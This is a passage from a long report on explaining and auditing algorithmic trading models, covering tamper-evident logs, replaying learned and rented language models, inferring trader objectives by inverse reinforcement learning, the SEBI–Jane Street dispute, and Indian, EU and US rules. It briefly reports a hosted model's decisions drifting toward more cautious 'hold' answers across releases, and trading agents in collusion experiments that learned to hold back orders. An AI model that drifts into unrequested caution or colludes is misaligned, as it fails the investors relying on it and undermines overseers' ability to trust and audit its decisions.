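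In a tamper-evident log, every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose the first entry records a decorrelation parameter of 0.1, and a month later somebody edits it to read 1. The entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in the second entry. Updating that copy changes the second entry's fingerprint too, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry.

A person with full control of the log could do this in seconds with a short program. The firm can guard against this by sending the newest fingerprint to an auditor at the end of each day, because a forged log would then produce a different fingerprint from the one the auditor holds. The auditor cannot work out the strategy from the fingerprint, so a firm that fears copying has little reason to refuse.

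A tamper-evident log protects entries once they are made, but it does not prevent false or missing entries. If Two Sigma had kept one, the log would have held the modeller's written requests and their approvals intact. It would have proved that engineers processed the changes, but not shown whether anyone understood them.

A firm can supplement the log with an automatic check that the running model is the one it approved. Mao and colleagues tested such a check by secretly replacing 14 strategies between approval and final release. The system caught all 14 replacements with the check and released all 14 without it. The check ran only once, at release, but Two Sigma's modeller changed models that were already live. A trading firm would therefore need to repeat the check for as long as the model trades, and include the parameters in it.

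### Models that keep learning

Some trading models update their parameters as they trade, so Tuesday's decision comes from a slightly different model than Monday's. The firm has to save the parameters used for each decision, or be able to rebuild them.

Saving the parameters of a small model is easy. The Mamba forecaster that Roy and colleagues studied has 5.7 million parameters, which take up about 23 megabytes at four bytes each. Saving a copy every trading day would take less than 6 gigabytes a year. A language model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each, so daily copies would take about 4.5 terabytes a year, and far more if the model updates after every trade.

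The alternative is to save one copy, keep all the later training data in order, and repeat the updates. This works perfectly for the simple tables of the Q-learning agents in the collusion experiments. It is less reliable for neural networks, because the processors that train them may add long lists of numbers in a different order on each run. This changes the rounding, and the small differences can grow over thousands of updates. A sensible compromise is to save regular copies and replay only the updates since the last one.

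### Models that belong to someone else

A fund that rents a language model cannot save its parameters. To measure the consequences, Han gave 32 invented financial cases, including trading and portfolio decisions, to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release matched the first one's usual decisions in every case. The match later fell to 90.6%, although the prompts and cases had not changed. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy".

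The provider can also withdraw the settings that make replay possible. Claude Opus 5 rejected Han's requests to set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's wording, and Anthropic had never let customers fix the random seed. Even when a customer fixes the settings that are available, a hosted model may give different answers. A dated release of Claude Haiku 4.5, with the temperature at zero, departed from its usual answer once in 320 runs, while a small model on Han's own computer never did. Han does not treat this one departure as an estimate of a rate.

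A fund in this position can still save the exact text that the model returned. If the provider later retires the model, an examiner can run the saved text through the fund's own optimiser and limits to replay every later step, but nobody can repeat the model's own step. Han also suggests running the model in-house or giving it less authority.

If an agent looks up prices or news while deciding, rerunning it with today's data tests a different decision. Khatchadourian distinguishes this kind of live rerun from a controlled replay, in which the examiner supplies the responses saved from the original run. Even in a controlled replay, the agent may request something it did not request the first time, so the examiner needs a rule for handling new requests.

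Matching decisions can also hide differences in how a model reached them. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, which gave language models 50 invented data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of the problems but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For a record with a negative trade price, it chose quarantine all three times but called the tool for alerting a person only in the first attempt.

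The record-keeping in that study had a fault that any firm could repeat. When the software could not find a decision in a model's answer, it logged a default, which for these problems was also "quarantine", without marking it as a default. If a fund's software recorded "hold" whenever it could not find a decision in its model's answer, the fund's records would look very consistent but include decisions the model never made.

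### When the replay matches

A successful replay shows that a given model, with given parameters and inputs, produces the recorded position, but not why it does. Han had a small Llama model judge 32 real credit applications with the temperature at zero. Every replay produced the same decisions and the same full text. The model approved all 32 applications, including 12 that the older credit model had denied, and its text gave no indication of why.

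In the example of the three overnight changes, the step from the signal to the forecast is a single multiplication that anyone can read. If a neural network replaced it, the swaps would still show that Tuesday's data raised the holding, but not which aspects of the data the network had responded to. To find out, the examiner would have to alter individual inputs or look inside the network, using the version identified in the records. A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output would not show which aspects mattered either.

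Replay cannot show a person's reasons either. At Two Sigma, it could show how the altered parameters changed a fund's holdings on any day for which the records survive. A court would need other evidence to decide whether the modeller altered the parameters to earn a larger bonus, as prosecutors allege.

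## Inferring a trader's objective from its trades alone

Clients and competitors of a trading firm rarely see its models or logs, but they may see its holdings. American mutual funds, for example, disclose theirs every quarter. A regulator can also obtain the orders the firm sent to an exchange. Researchers have two main ways of inferring a trader's objective from such data. Inverse optimisation assumes each portfolio is the best answer to a known type of problem and solves for its unknown parameters, such as the investor's tolerance for risk. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function under which the trader's actions are the most rewarding ones available.

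### Risk tolerance from holdings

In *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, Yu, Wang and Dong (2020) used the Markowitz model to infer risk tolerance from a portfolio's weights. Their program searches for the risk tolerance whose optimal portfolio is closest to the observed one, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous estimate. It also needs a forecast return for every asset. The researchers could not see the fund managers' forecasts, so they used average past returns.

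The program recovered the risk tolerance almost perfectly from portfolios that the researchers had generated with the same formula, so this result confirms little more than that the program works.

The researchers then tested the method on nine portfolios from an in-house trading system based on deep reinforcement learning. They had set each portfolio's target annual return at 10%, 20% or 30% and its number of stocks at 10, 50 or 100. The system rebalanced the portfolios daily from April 2019 to December 2020. A higher target calls for more risk, so the researchers knew the correct order of the three risk tolerances for each number of stocks. The estimates were mostly in that order, although three of the nine swung sharply around the market crash of March 2020. The estimates also shrank as the number of stocks grew, which the researchers attribute mainly to a numerical side effect of the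 formula. The method could therefore rank portfolios with the same number of stocks, but its estimates were not comparable between portfolios with different numbers of stocks.

The researchers had no true risk tolerances to check against for seven real mutual funds, so they compared their ranking with the funds' betas, which measure how strongly a fund moves with the market. The two mostly agreed. But an analyst can calculate beta without knowing the manager's aims, so the agreement shows only that the estimates reflect how risky the holdings are. Two of the seven funds track the S&P 500, so they hold each company in proportion to its weight in the index, whatever the manager thinks about risk. Yet the method gave these two a risk tolerance that varied between 0.2 and 0.5.

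### Three explanations for one portfolio

The difficulty comes from the formula itself. Let λ be the trader's risk aversion, which is twice the γ of the earlier Markowitz formula. The trader picks the weights w that maximise

μᵀw − (λ/2) wᵀΣw,

where μ holds the forecast returns above cash and Σ is the risk matrix. At the maximum, buying slightly more of any asset adds as much expected return as it costs in risk. This gives μ = λΣw, and therefore

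w = (1/λ) Σ⁻¹μ.

If the assets are uncorrelated, each asset's weight is its forecast return divided by the product of λ and its variance. Suppose two such assets have variances of 0.04 and 0.01. A trader who forecasts returns of 8% and 3% and has a λ of 5 puts 0.08 / (5 × 0.04) = 40% in the first asset and 0.03 / (5 × 0.01) = 60% in the second. A trader who forecasts twice the returns, 16% and 6%, but is also twice as risk-averse, with a λ of 10, holds the same weights. A third trader, who makes no forecasts and always splits the money 40/60, holds them too.

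Multiplying the forecasts and λ by the same positive number does not change the weights, so infinitely many optimising traders fit this portfolio. Yu, Wang and Dong got a single value of λ because they supplied the forecasts. If past returns averaged 8% and 3%, their method would give a λ of 5 for all three traders.

The ambiguity is worse if the fund must always be fully invested, because the two forecasts then affect the allocation only through their difference. A trader with a λ of 5 who expects 6% and 1% also holds 40/60.

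A change in the market can help, as long as the traders keep their forecasts, but watching them for longer under the same conditions would not. The table shows what each trader would hold in the first and second assets, with any remainder in cash.

| Change in the market | Forecasts 8% and 3%, λ = 5 | Forecasts 16% and 6%, λ = 10 | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% and 60% | 40% and 60% | 40% and 60% |
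| The first asset's variance doubles | 20% and 60% | 20% and 60% | 40% and 60% |
| Holding the first asset costs 2% a year | 30% and 60% | 35% and 60% | 40% and 60% |

Doubling the variance identifies the trader that follows a fixed rule but cannot distinguish the two optimising traders. The 2% charge distinguishes all three because its size is known. It removes a quarter of the first trader's forecast return on the asset but only an eighth of the second trader's. In practice, a trader may revise its forecasts when the charge is introduced, and an outsider would not see the revision.

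Knowing a fund's limits also helps. If its rules cap the second asset at 60%, a 60% holding shows only that the forecast was at least 3% for a trader with a λ of 5, so the outsider should rely on the first asset instead. An outsider who doesn't know the limits has to infer them too. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) attempts this, but acknowledges that inferring a reward is ill-posed even without constraints.

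In *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025) state formal conditions for recovering both risk aversion and trading costs. Market conditions must vary enough, some assumption must fix the scale of the numbers, and no two assets may look identical. They tested their method on simulated investors whose preferences they had set, with risk aversion between 1 and 10. Each investor made 100 decisions about ten assets.

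The estimates of risk aversion were too high by 4.3 on average. The 95% confidence intervals should have contained the true value about 95% of the time, but in the main test they never did. In a second test, with sudden changes in volatility or trading costs, they contained it in 31% to 39% of cases. The paper describes its recovery of trading costs as accurate, but the average error was 0.26 on a parameter whose true values ran from 0 to 0.5. Some of these problems may come from the particular estimator. Still, the program had the investors' actual forecasts and risk matrix, which a real outsider would not have.

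Another approach is to assume part of the investor's objective rather than infer all of it from trades. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal* (2025) includes an IRL algorithm that estimates other parameters of an investor's reward, but the analyst has to enter the investor's risk aversion first.

### Recognising accounts by their orders

Order records contain far more detail than quarterly holdings. Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012), in *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies*, proposed describing traders by the reward functions most likely to have produced their actions. They tested this in a simulated market, where they knew each trader's strategy and could run the simulation until they had seen all of its behaviour.

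A follow-up, *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification* by Yang, Qiao and colleagues, used a month of records from real accounts trading the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. The records listed every order, change and cancellation to the millisecond, with the account that made it. Several of the researchers had worked for the US futures regulator, which could use such methods to detect fraud.

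Five variables described each moment: the account's own position, and the balance of buy and sell orders at four price levels. Each variable could be low, neutral or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. In any state, a trader could take any of 22 actions, such as placing an order at the best available price or cancelling one. A program then looked for rewards that would make the trader's observed actions the best choices.

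A reward of zero for everything passes this test, because then no action is better than any other. The researchers therefore needed another rule to choose among the rewards that pass. The linear method from the earlier study favours the reward that puts the chosen action furthest ahead of the alternatives. The newer method assumes that similar states have similar rewards, and ranks actions by how often the trader chose them.

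The researchers took ten of the busiest accounts and computed rewards for 80 samples of trading from each. They trained a classifier on 60 of each account's samples to tell which of two accounts a sample came from, then tested it on the other 20. It was right 96.5% of the time with the newer method and 60.4% with the linear method, compared with 50% for guessing. An existing scheme based on volumes and positions had put only 36% of 120 active accounts in the same category throughout the month.

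These figures measure how well the program recognised accounts. The researchers did not know what any account was trying to achieve, so they could not check whether the inferred rewards were correct. The program may be able to recognise an account from its habits alone. Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the logarithm of the probability that the trader takes each action is a reward that always fits perfectly. This amounts to saying that the trader likes doing whatever it usually does. Such a reward could distinguish accounts very well while giving no information about their purpose.

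If traders stayed recognisable over longer periods, a regulator might spot a banned trader operating through a new account. But the study does not show how long a trader stays recognisable, because the test samples came from the same four weeks as the training samples.

Some newer work uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to copy traders. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to match expert behaviour, then improves it with further reinforcement learning. A policy can match an expert closely without anyone having found the expert's real objective, so a close match is not evidence about what that objective is.

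### Rewards that lead to the same trades

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a whole family of reward functions leads to the same behaviour. Take any reward r(s, a) for action a in state s, and assign every state an arbitrary number h(s). The altered reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

has the same best actions as the original. Here δ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward in the next period counts today. This technique, called reward shaping, normally serves to speed up training, but it also limits what an outsider can infer.

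Suppose a trader cares only about profit and δ is 0.95. Let h be $10 whenever the trader has an open position and zero otherwise. The altered reward then adds $9.50 for opening a position, deducts $0.50 for each period of keeping it, and deducts $10 for closing it. If the trader opens a position, keeps it for one period and then closes it, the discounted changes to its reward sum to 9.50 − 0.475 − 9.025 = 0. The sum is also zero for any other holding period, so the trader has no reason to change its trades. An outsider who fitted this reward to the trades might wrongly report that the trader likes opening positions and is reluctant to close them, and no trade in this market could reveal the error.

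In a model like the one for the E-Mini, with 243 states and 22 actions, the reward function has 5,346 values. Knowing the exact probability of every action in every state would provide only 5,103 independent facts, because the 22 probabilities in each state must sum to one. The difference of 243, one number for each state, is the freedom to choose h. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, and found that such ambiguity can remain even with infinite data.

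Observing behaviour in a second market can remove the ambiguity about a trader's objective. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward, but different discount rates or different odds of moving from one state to another, can determine that reward up to a constant. The difference must be large enough by a formal criterion, and the agents must choose with the kind of randomness the theory assumes.

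The $10 example shows why. Suppose the exchange changes so that only half of all orders go through, but the altered reward still pays $9.50 for each attempt to open a position. Reward shaping in the new market would justify only $4.75. The trader with the altered reward therefore gains an extra $4.75 from every attempt, so it would place orders that lose up to that much on average, which a trader who cared only about profit would not do.

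Rewards that fit a trader's past behaviour equally well can give different predictions of how it will respond to a new rule. Some predictions hold despite this ambiguity, as Rawat and Rust note. In the table above, an outsider who had ruled out the fixed rule could predict the response to a doubled variance without knowing whether λ was 5 or 10.

An outsider with data from only one market can still get a unique answer by assuming the reward for one action in every state, for example that doing nothing always earns zero. There are then as many unknowns as facts, so the outsider can solve for the remaining rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions. Assuming that doing nothing earns zero would usually be wrong for a trader with an open position, because the position gains or loses money in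 the meantime.

### Traders that make mistakes

IRL also needs an assumption about how well the trader pursues its objective. The over-pruning agents in the collusion experiments were rewarded only for profit, but they had learned to place orders too small to maximize it. An outsider who assumed that they traded optimally would wrongly attribute their caution to some other aim, such as avoiding risk. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies such errors, which arise when the assumed link between reward and behaviour differs from the real one.

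The outsider cannot infer both the trader's objective and its mistakes from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward (its objective) and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Many combinations of the two produce the same actions. The 40/60 trader could have the Markowitz objective and a competent planner. It could also have the opposite objective and a planner that always picks the worst option by that objective, or any objective and a planner that ignores it and always holds 40/60.

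Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd combinations are about as simple as any that fit the trades, so preferring the simplest combination does not rule them out. For the 40/60 trader, "always hold 40/60" is the shortest description. The outsider has to assume something about the kinds of mistakes the trader makes, and cannot get that assumption from more trades.

The firm that runs an automated trader has its reward function on file, but the reward function that best fits the trades may differ from it. They would differ for the earlier policy that was rewarded for growth and learned to hold recent winners. The inferred reward function would then summarise the trader's learned behaviour, and someone with both functions could compare them.

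Watching a second market is also a less reliable way to infer the objective of a learned policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's theorem requires each agent to respond well to its own market. A policy that finished training before the market changed may keep trading as it did before, and an outsider could mistake this for evidence about its reward. An examiner who controls the policy can retrain it or test it in chosen conditions, but an outsider has to wait for suitable conditions to occur.

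### SEBI and Jane Street

The same trades can be lawful or manipulative depending on why the trader made them, so regulators sometimes have to judge a trader's purpose. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) and the trading firm Jane Street are in a dispute over the firm's aims, though neither side's case depends on what an AI agent learned in training.

In July 2025, SEBI accused four companies in the Jane Street group of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares (*Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group*, 2025). The alleged manipulation took place on 18 option expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025 (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). SEBI says the firm bought shares and futures to hold the index up while building much of its position in options that would gain from a fall, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’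 case on 21 October*. SEBI barred the firm from the market and demanded 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million, as converted by Fortune, 2025) in what it called unlawful gains. It lifted the ban after Jane Street deposited the money.

SEBI's case draws on where Jane Street made and lost money. *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (The New Indian Express, 2026) gives SEBI's figures for all the group's trading in India from January 2023 to March 2025, not just on the disputed days. The group gained 443.6 billion rupees on index options but lost 72.1 billion on stock futures, 1.9 billion on index futures and 2.9 billion on shares. If SEBI is right about the purpose of the trades, losses of this kind were the cost of moving the index.

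Jane Street calls its trades conventional index arbitrage, which means buying an index where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If option prices imply a higher value for the index than the shares in it do, an arbitrageur buys the shares and sells the index through options. SEBI describes the same two kinds of trade. An arbitrageur also expects one side to lose money when the other gains, so losses on shares and futures are consistent with both Jane Street's account and SEBI's.

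The relative size of the two sides is more informative. In a hypothetical example, a trader buys $10 million of shares and sells $10 million of the index through options. If the index falls by 1%, the trader loses $0.1 million on the shares and gains $0.1 million on the options, so it gains nothing by pushing the index down. If the options position is worth $70 million instead, the same fall earns the trader $0.7 million on the options and loses it $0.1 million on the shares. A lopsided position like this gives the trader a motive to manipulate the index but does not prove that it did so. A firm that honestly expected the index to fall could hold the same options, with the shares as a partial hedge.

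Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported that Jane Street repeated its denial before the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026. Its counsel argued that the bank shares had sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. This is some evidence that the firm was not controlling prices at those moments, but weaker evidence about what it intended, since other traders can overwhelm an attempt to move a price and a few instances may not be typical.

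Two earlier reviews had reached a different conclusion from the order. The National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and SEBI's own surveillance department that December reportedly found no proof that Jane Street's trades had moved the index to benefit its options, and recommended no further action. *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (Republic World, 2025) reports that Jane Street has asked how two SEBI departments could disagree about the same trading data. The departments may have disagreed because the trades fit more than one purpose, or because each department asked different questions or applied a different standard of proof.

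Each side wants information from the other. Jane Street is asking for the earlier review and for order logs that identify the traders on the other side of its trades. SEBI replies that it has handed over more than 10 gigabytes of data, and that those traders' identities are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion with them. SEBI wants Jane Street to explain the reasons for its trades, and its counsel told the tribunal that the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could show it had not manipulated the market. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, and Mint reported that the ruling was due on 21 October 2026. SEBI said the matter was still under investigation, and a ruling on the documents would not settle whether the firm manipulated the index.

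In the meantime, SEBI has told exchanges to watch the group's dealings for the patterns named in the order, according to a circular from the National Stock Exchange of India. The exchanges can look for those patterns without deciding what purpose they served. To establish the purpose, an investigator would learn more from the firm's internal records. If its systems had logged a gap between share and option prices before each purchase, the investigator could use a replay to check whether the gap was real and whether it justified trades of that size. Messages between traders about wanting to move the index would instead suggest manipulation.

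## India's rule for black-box trading algorithms, compared with the EU and US

Regulators can require trading firms to keep explanations and records before a dispute like the one between SEBI and Jane Street begins. SEBI introduced some requirements of this kind for retail investors in its circular of 4 February 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. The circular covers algorithms that send customers' orders through a broker's API, the interface that connects outside software to the broker. Anyone who sells a "black-box" algorithm must keep a research report on it.

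### White boxes, black boxes and tagged orders

The circular calls an algorithm white-box if its logic is disclosed and replicable, and black-box if the user cannot see how it works. The category therefore depends on what the user knows about the algorithm, not on its complexity. A one-line rule to buy a stock when its price passes its 50-day average is a black box if the seller keeps the rule secret. A neural network with published parameters is harder to classify. Anyone could run it and get the same orders, but a footnote says that users must also be able to understand a white-box algorithm's rules, and nobody can work out the network's rules by reading its parameters.

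A black-box provider must register with SEBI as a research analyst, a licence meant for people who publish investment recommendations. It must also maintain a detailed research report for each algorithm and confirm to the exchanges that it has done so. SEBI does not regulate other providers, though they need an exchange's approval. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) gave one firm, AlgoBulls, provisional approval as a "White Box" provider in its November 2025 circular *Algo Provider*. According to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, an analyst who wants to offer a black-box algorithm must also become an approved provider, and a provider cannot host black boxes for several outside analysts. The firm that runs the algorithm is therefore responsible for the report.

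Brokers need an exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer and for any later modification. Every order carries a tag issued by the exchange, which can use a kill switch to stop all orders from one algorithm. Providers' strategies run on the broker's servers, and NSE considers this central to risk control and confidentiality. SEBI also told the exchanges to set out safeguards for the strategies, such as nondisclosure agreements and encrypted submissions. Providers still have to trust both the broker and the exchange not to copy their strategies.

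The rules are lighter for investors who write their own algorithms. They must register an algorithm only if it sends more than 10 orders a second to an exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. Slower algorithms need only a standard tag on their orders. The language models in Alpha Arena made a decision every two to three minutes, so an Indian investor who built a similar agent would be far below the threshold. The agent would need no registration or research report, even if the investor could not explain its trades.

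SEBI planned to start applying the framework on 1 August 2025, then postponed the date to 1 October. On 30 September, SEBI (2025) let brokers who were ready begin the next day and set deadlines for the rest. Brokers had to register their products and a few strategies by 30 November, for example, and join a test session by 3 January 2026. From 5 January, those who had missed a deadline could not sign up new retail clients for this kind of trading. The full framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

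### When a model retrains itself

A black-box provider must register an algorithm as new and write a new report if there is "any change in the logic governing the algo". The circular does not define "logic". Switching from a 50-day average to a rule based on company earnings would clearly count. Retraining a neural network is harder to classify, because it changes the parameters but not the code.

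If "logic" means the code, a model could retrain every night for years without a new registration. The unapproved changes at Two Sigma would not have required one either, since they altered parameters outside the locked code. If "logic" means the rule that links inputs to orders, every retraining would require a new registration and a new report. A model that retrains each trading day would need about 250 of each a year, and one that updates after every trade could not realistically comply.

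The words "any change" support the broader reading, but the burden of complying with it would push providers and exchanges towards the narrower one. SEBI left the exchanges to specify when an algorithm needs fresh approval. According to Finsec Law Advisors' summary, NSE's standards also require algorithms that clients write themselves to be re-approved after a change in logic.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, defines material changes in a way that suits learned models better. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) includes any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Firms must timestamp, approve and record such changes, and test the algorithm again. The briefing lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. Two Sigma's altered parameters would have counted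 as a material change because they changed the models' forecasts.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when a retraining moves a holding by more than 0.5 percentage points. Ten weekly retrainings that each add 0.3 points would raise the holding by 3 points without triggering a test. If the firm instead compared each new version with the last one it had tested, the second retraining would trigger a test because the holding would have risen by 0.6 points.

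The comparison has to cover individual decisions, because a check on overall accuracy would have missed the 23 decisions that changed between Han's two credit models. An exchange could use the same idea to define "logic". The provider would register its retraining procedure and a limit on how far the portfolio weights may move, and would register again only if the weights moved further than that.

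### What a research report can explain

In the earlier example, a 3% forecast and a cap produced a 4% holding. In a good research report, the provider might explain that the algorithm favours companies with improving earnings and never puts more than 4% in one stock. An investigator could use the tag on the order to find that report. But the provider wrote it before the trade, so it could not contain that day's earnings data or the 3% forecast. It would apply equally well to every other stock the algorithm held at 4%.

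The circular does not specify what a research report must contain, and it does not require the provider to send the report to the exchange or show it to customers. SEBI can inspect the records of licensed research analysts, and its 2014 regulations already require analysts to keep the rationale for each recommendation for five years. The circular does not specify whether every automatic order counts as a recommendation. If so, the provider would need a reason for each order.

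A provider can also write an inaccurate report in good faith. For example, a provider could have correctly described the objective of the trading agents in the collusion experiments without realizing that they had learned to hold back their orders. The exchanges must test algorithms in simulation, but the circular does not require them to check the research report against the results.

SEBI has proposed much more detailed record-keeping for AI. Its consultation paper *Guidelines for responsible usage of AI/ML in Indian securities markets* (June 2025) would have firms document model versions, be able to replay them, and keep logs complete enough to reconstruct events in order. Firms would store input and output data for at least five years and document each model's logic so that its outcomes are "explainable, traceable and repeatable". A team with no role in developing the system would audit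 it, and SEBI would receive the findings. Firms that use AI to trade or manage portfolios would tell their customers so and disclose the model's limitations and accuracy.

These records would greatly help to explain the 4% holding if the firm had kept the old model for as long as the data. But replaying a decision does more to make it "traceable" and "repeatable" than "explainable", as Han showed by replaying the decisions of a language model that approved loans.

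The proposals are not yet rules. In mid-November 2026, SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that detailed guidelines would come soon (Business Standard, *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection*, 2026). Business Today reported on 21 November that SEBI was still preparing them (*SEBI's AI rules*, 2026). Pandey has also promised kill switches, human oversight and clear accountability, and said that regulated firms remain responsible for what their AI does (Asianet Newsable, *SEBI to release guidelines for AI use in capital markets very soon*, 2026).

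India's central bank has been more accommodating about models that a firm buys from a vendor and cannot inspect. *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) describes guidance that the bank issued on 3 December. Banks and other regulated firms that cannot see a model's design or training data may test its outputs against benchmarks, try it on past data and check that its results are stable. The firms remain accountable for the outcomes. These tests can show that a model has worked well without revealing why, so a model could pass them even if the bank using it cannot explain a particular decision. The guidance does not replace SEBI's rules for trading algorithms.

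### Explainability in the EU

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, lets national regulators require a firm to describe its algorithmic trading strategies, trading limits, main risk controls and tests, either regularly or at any time. High-frequency traders must also keep records of all their orders in time sequence, including cancelled ones. A companion regulation, MiFIR, requires firms to identify in their transaction reports the algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that executed it. This helps an investigator separate the choice of asset from the splitting of the order.

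A strategy description has the same limits as an Indian research report. The regulator can learn from it how the firm expects the algorithm to trade, and can see from the order records how the algorithm traded. Neither explains why the algorithm took any particular position, though a large difference between them would be a good reason to investigate.

ESMA acknowledges that MiFID II and its technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, do not specifically address AI. But RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate. ESMA concludes from this rule that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their decisions.

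That conclusion goes further than the rule. A compliance officer could understand an agent's inputs, reward and risk limits in general terms and still be unable to say why it holds 4% of the portfolio in one stock. ESMA does not specify whether an adequate explanation must cover individual positions, or how a firm should show that its explanation is faithful to the model. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* advises clients to address AI specifically in the annual self-assessment required by RTS 6. A regulator can review that document, but ESMA (2026) describes its briefing as non-binding, so a regulator could penalise a firm with an unexplained model only if the firm breached MiFID II or RTS 6 itself.

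These rules apply even when a person approves every order, if a computer set the order's price, timing, size or another parameter. A program that only identifies investment opportunities is exempt if the execution is not algorithmic. If a language model recommends buying Nvidia and a portfolio manager decides how much to buy and places the order by hand, the rules do not apply, even if the model supplied the whole reason for the purchase.

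Firms that use someone else's algorithm remain fully responsible for it. ESMA expects their contracts to give them access to data, test documents and records, and to let them suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A fund that rents a language model could easily save its answers and stop using it. Getting the developer to share training data or parameters would be much harder, and ESMA does not specify whether a fund needs that information to have an "adequate understanding" of the model.

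RTS 6 is more concrete about controls. Firms need hard blocks that stop any order above a set price, value or volume, and traders must not be able to override them on their own. ESMA wants firms that use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI to consider the risks of the signals these methods produce when setting the limits. A record of a blocked order can explain why a fund does not own a stock that its model tried to buy. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control stops an order, but the count alone would not identify the stock.

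The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds little to this. ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the Act, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. The financial uses on the list are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and people significantly affected by their decisions can in many cases demand an explanation. Investors have no such right under the Act when an AI fund loses money. The Act's lighter transparency rules may apply to a trading system that interacts directly with people, but disclosing that the system is AI does not explain its trades.

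### The American dispute over source code

In 2015, the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed Regulation Automated Trading. The rule would have required certain algorithmic traders to keep their source code and show it to the CFTC and the Justice Department on request. The agencies would not have needed a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court. After strong objections, the CFTC proposed a version in 2016 that required its staff to get the commissioners' approval for each request. It adopted neither version and withdrew the proposal in 2020. In its place, the CFTC adopted principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.

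Timothy Massad, who chaired the CFTC when it made both proposals, argued that the agency might need the code to reconstruct a market disruption. Supporters also pointed out that the CFTC already inspected other confidential records without a subpoena. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner, replied that source code was valuable private property and that the subpoena process protected its owners' rights. Trading firms feared that a leak or a hack of the agency's computers would expose their strategies to competitors.

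The dispute was over both whether a firm must preserve its code and how easily the government may read it, but regulators could settle these issues separately. Preservation matters more than quick access for explaining an old position. Investigators lose little by waiting two months for a subpoena if the firm has kept every version of its code, but they can't examine a version it has overwritten, however quickly they get access. A firm can also preserve code on its own computers without revealing any secrets. Quick access matters more when an algorithm is disrupting the market, but an exchange can stop the orders first and look for the cause later.

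Source code would still not have been enough to explain a learned system's allocations. Two funds could use identical network code, with six layers and a reward for growth, and hold completely different stocks.

The table compares what authorities can see under each set of rules and what firms have to provide.

| Rules | Who may see what | When | What the rules demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's 2025 circular | Exchanges see registrations, tests and tagged orders; SEBI can inspect the research report | Before first use, after changes and during trading | Records and controls, with a general account of each black-box strategy |
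| SEBI's AI proposals, not in force | SEBI sees audit findings and accuracy results; the firm keeps logs and data | Periodically, with data kept for at least five years | Documented logic, records and controls |
| MiFID II and RTS 6 | National regulators see strategy descriptions, limits, tests and order records | Regularly or on request | Records and controls; ESMA's guidance adds explainability |
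| US derivatives rules | The CFTC can inspect required trading records and subpoena source code | During inspections and investigations | Records and controls |

None of the rules in force requires a firm to record a reason for each position. Regulators have mostly wanted to stop algorithms from disrupting markets, and a limit on order size works for that purpose whether or not anyone understands the model.

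### Agents that customers connect themselves

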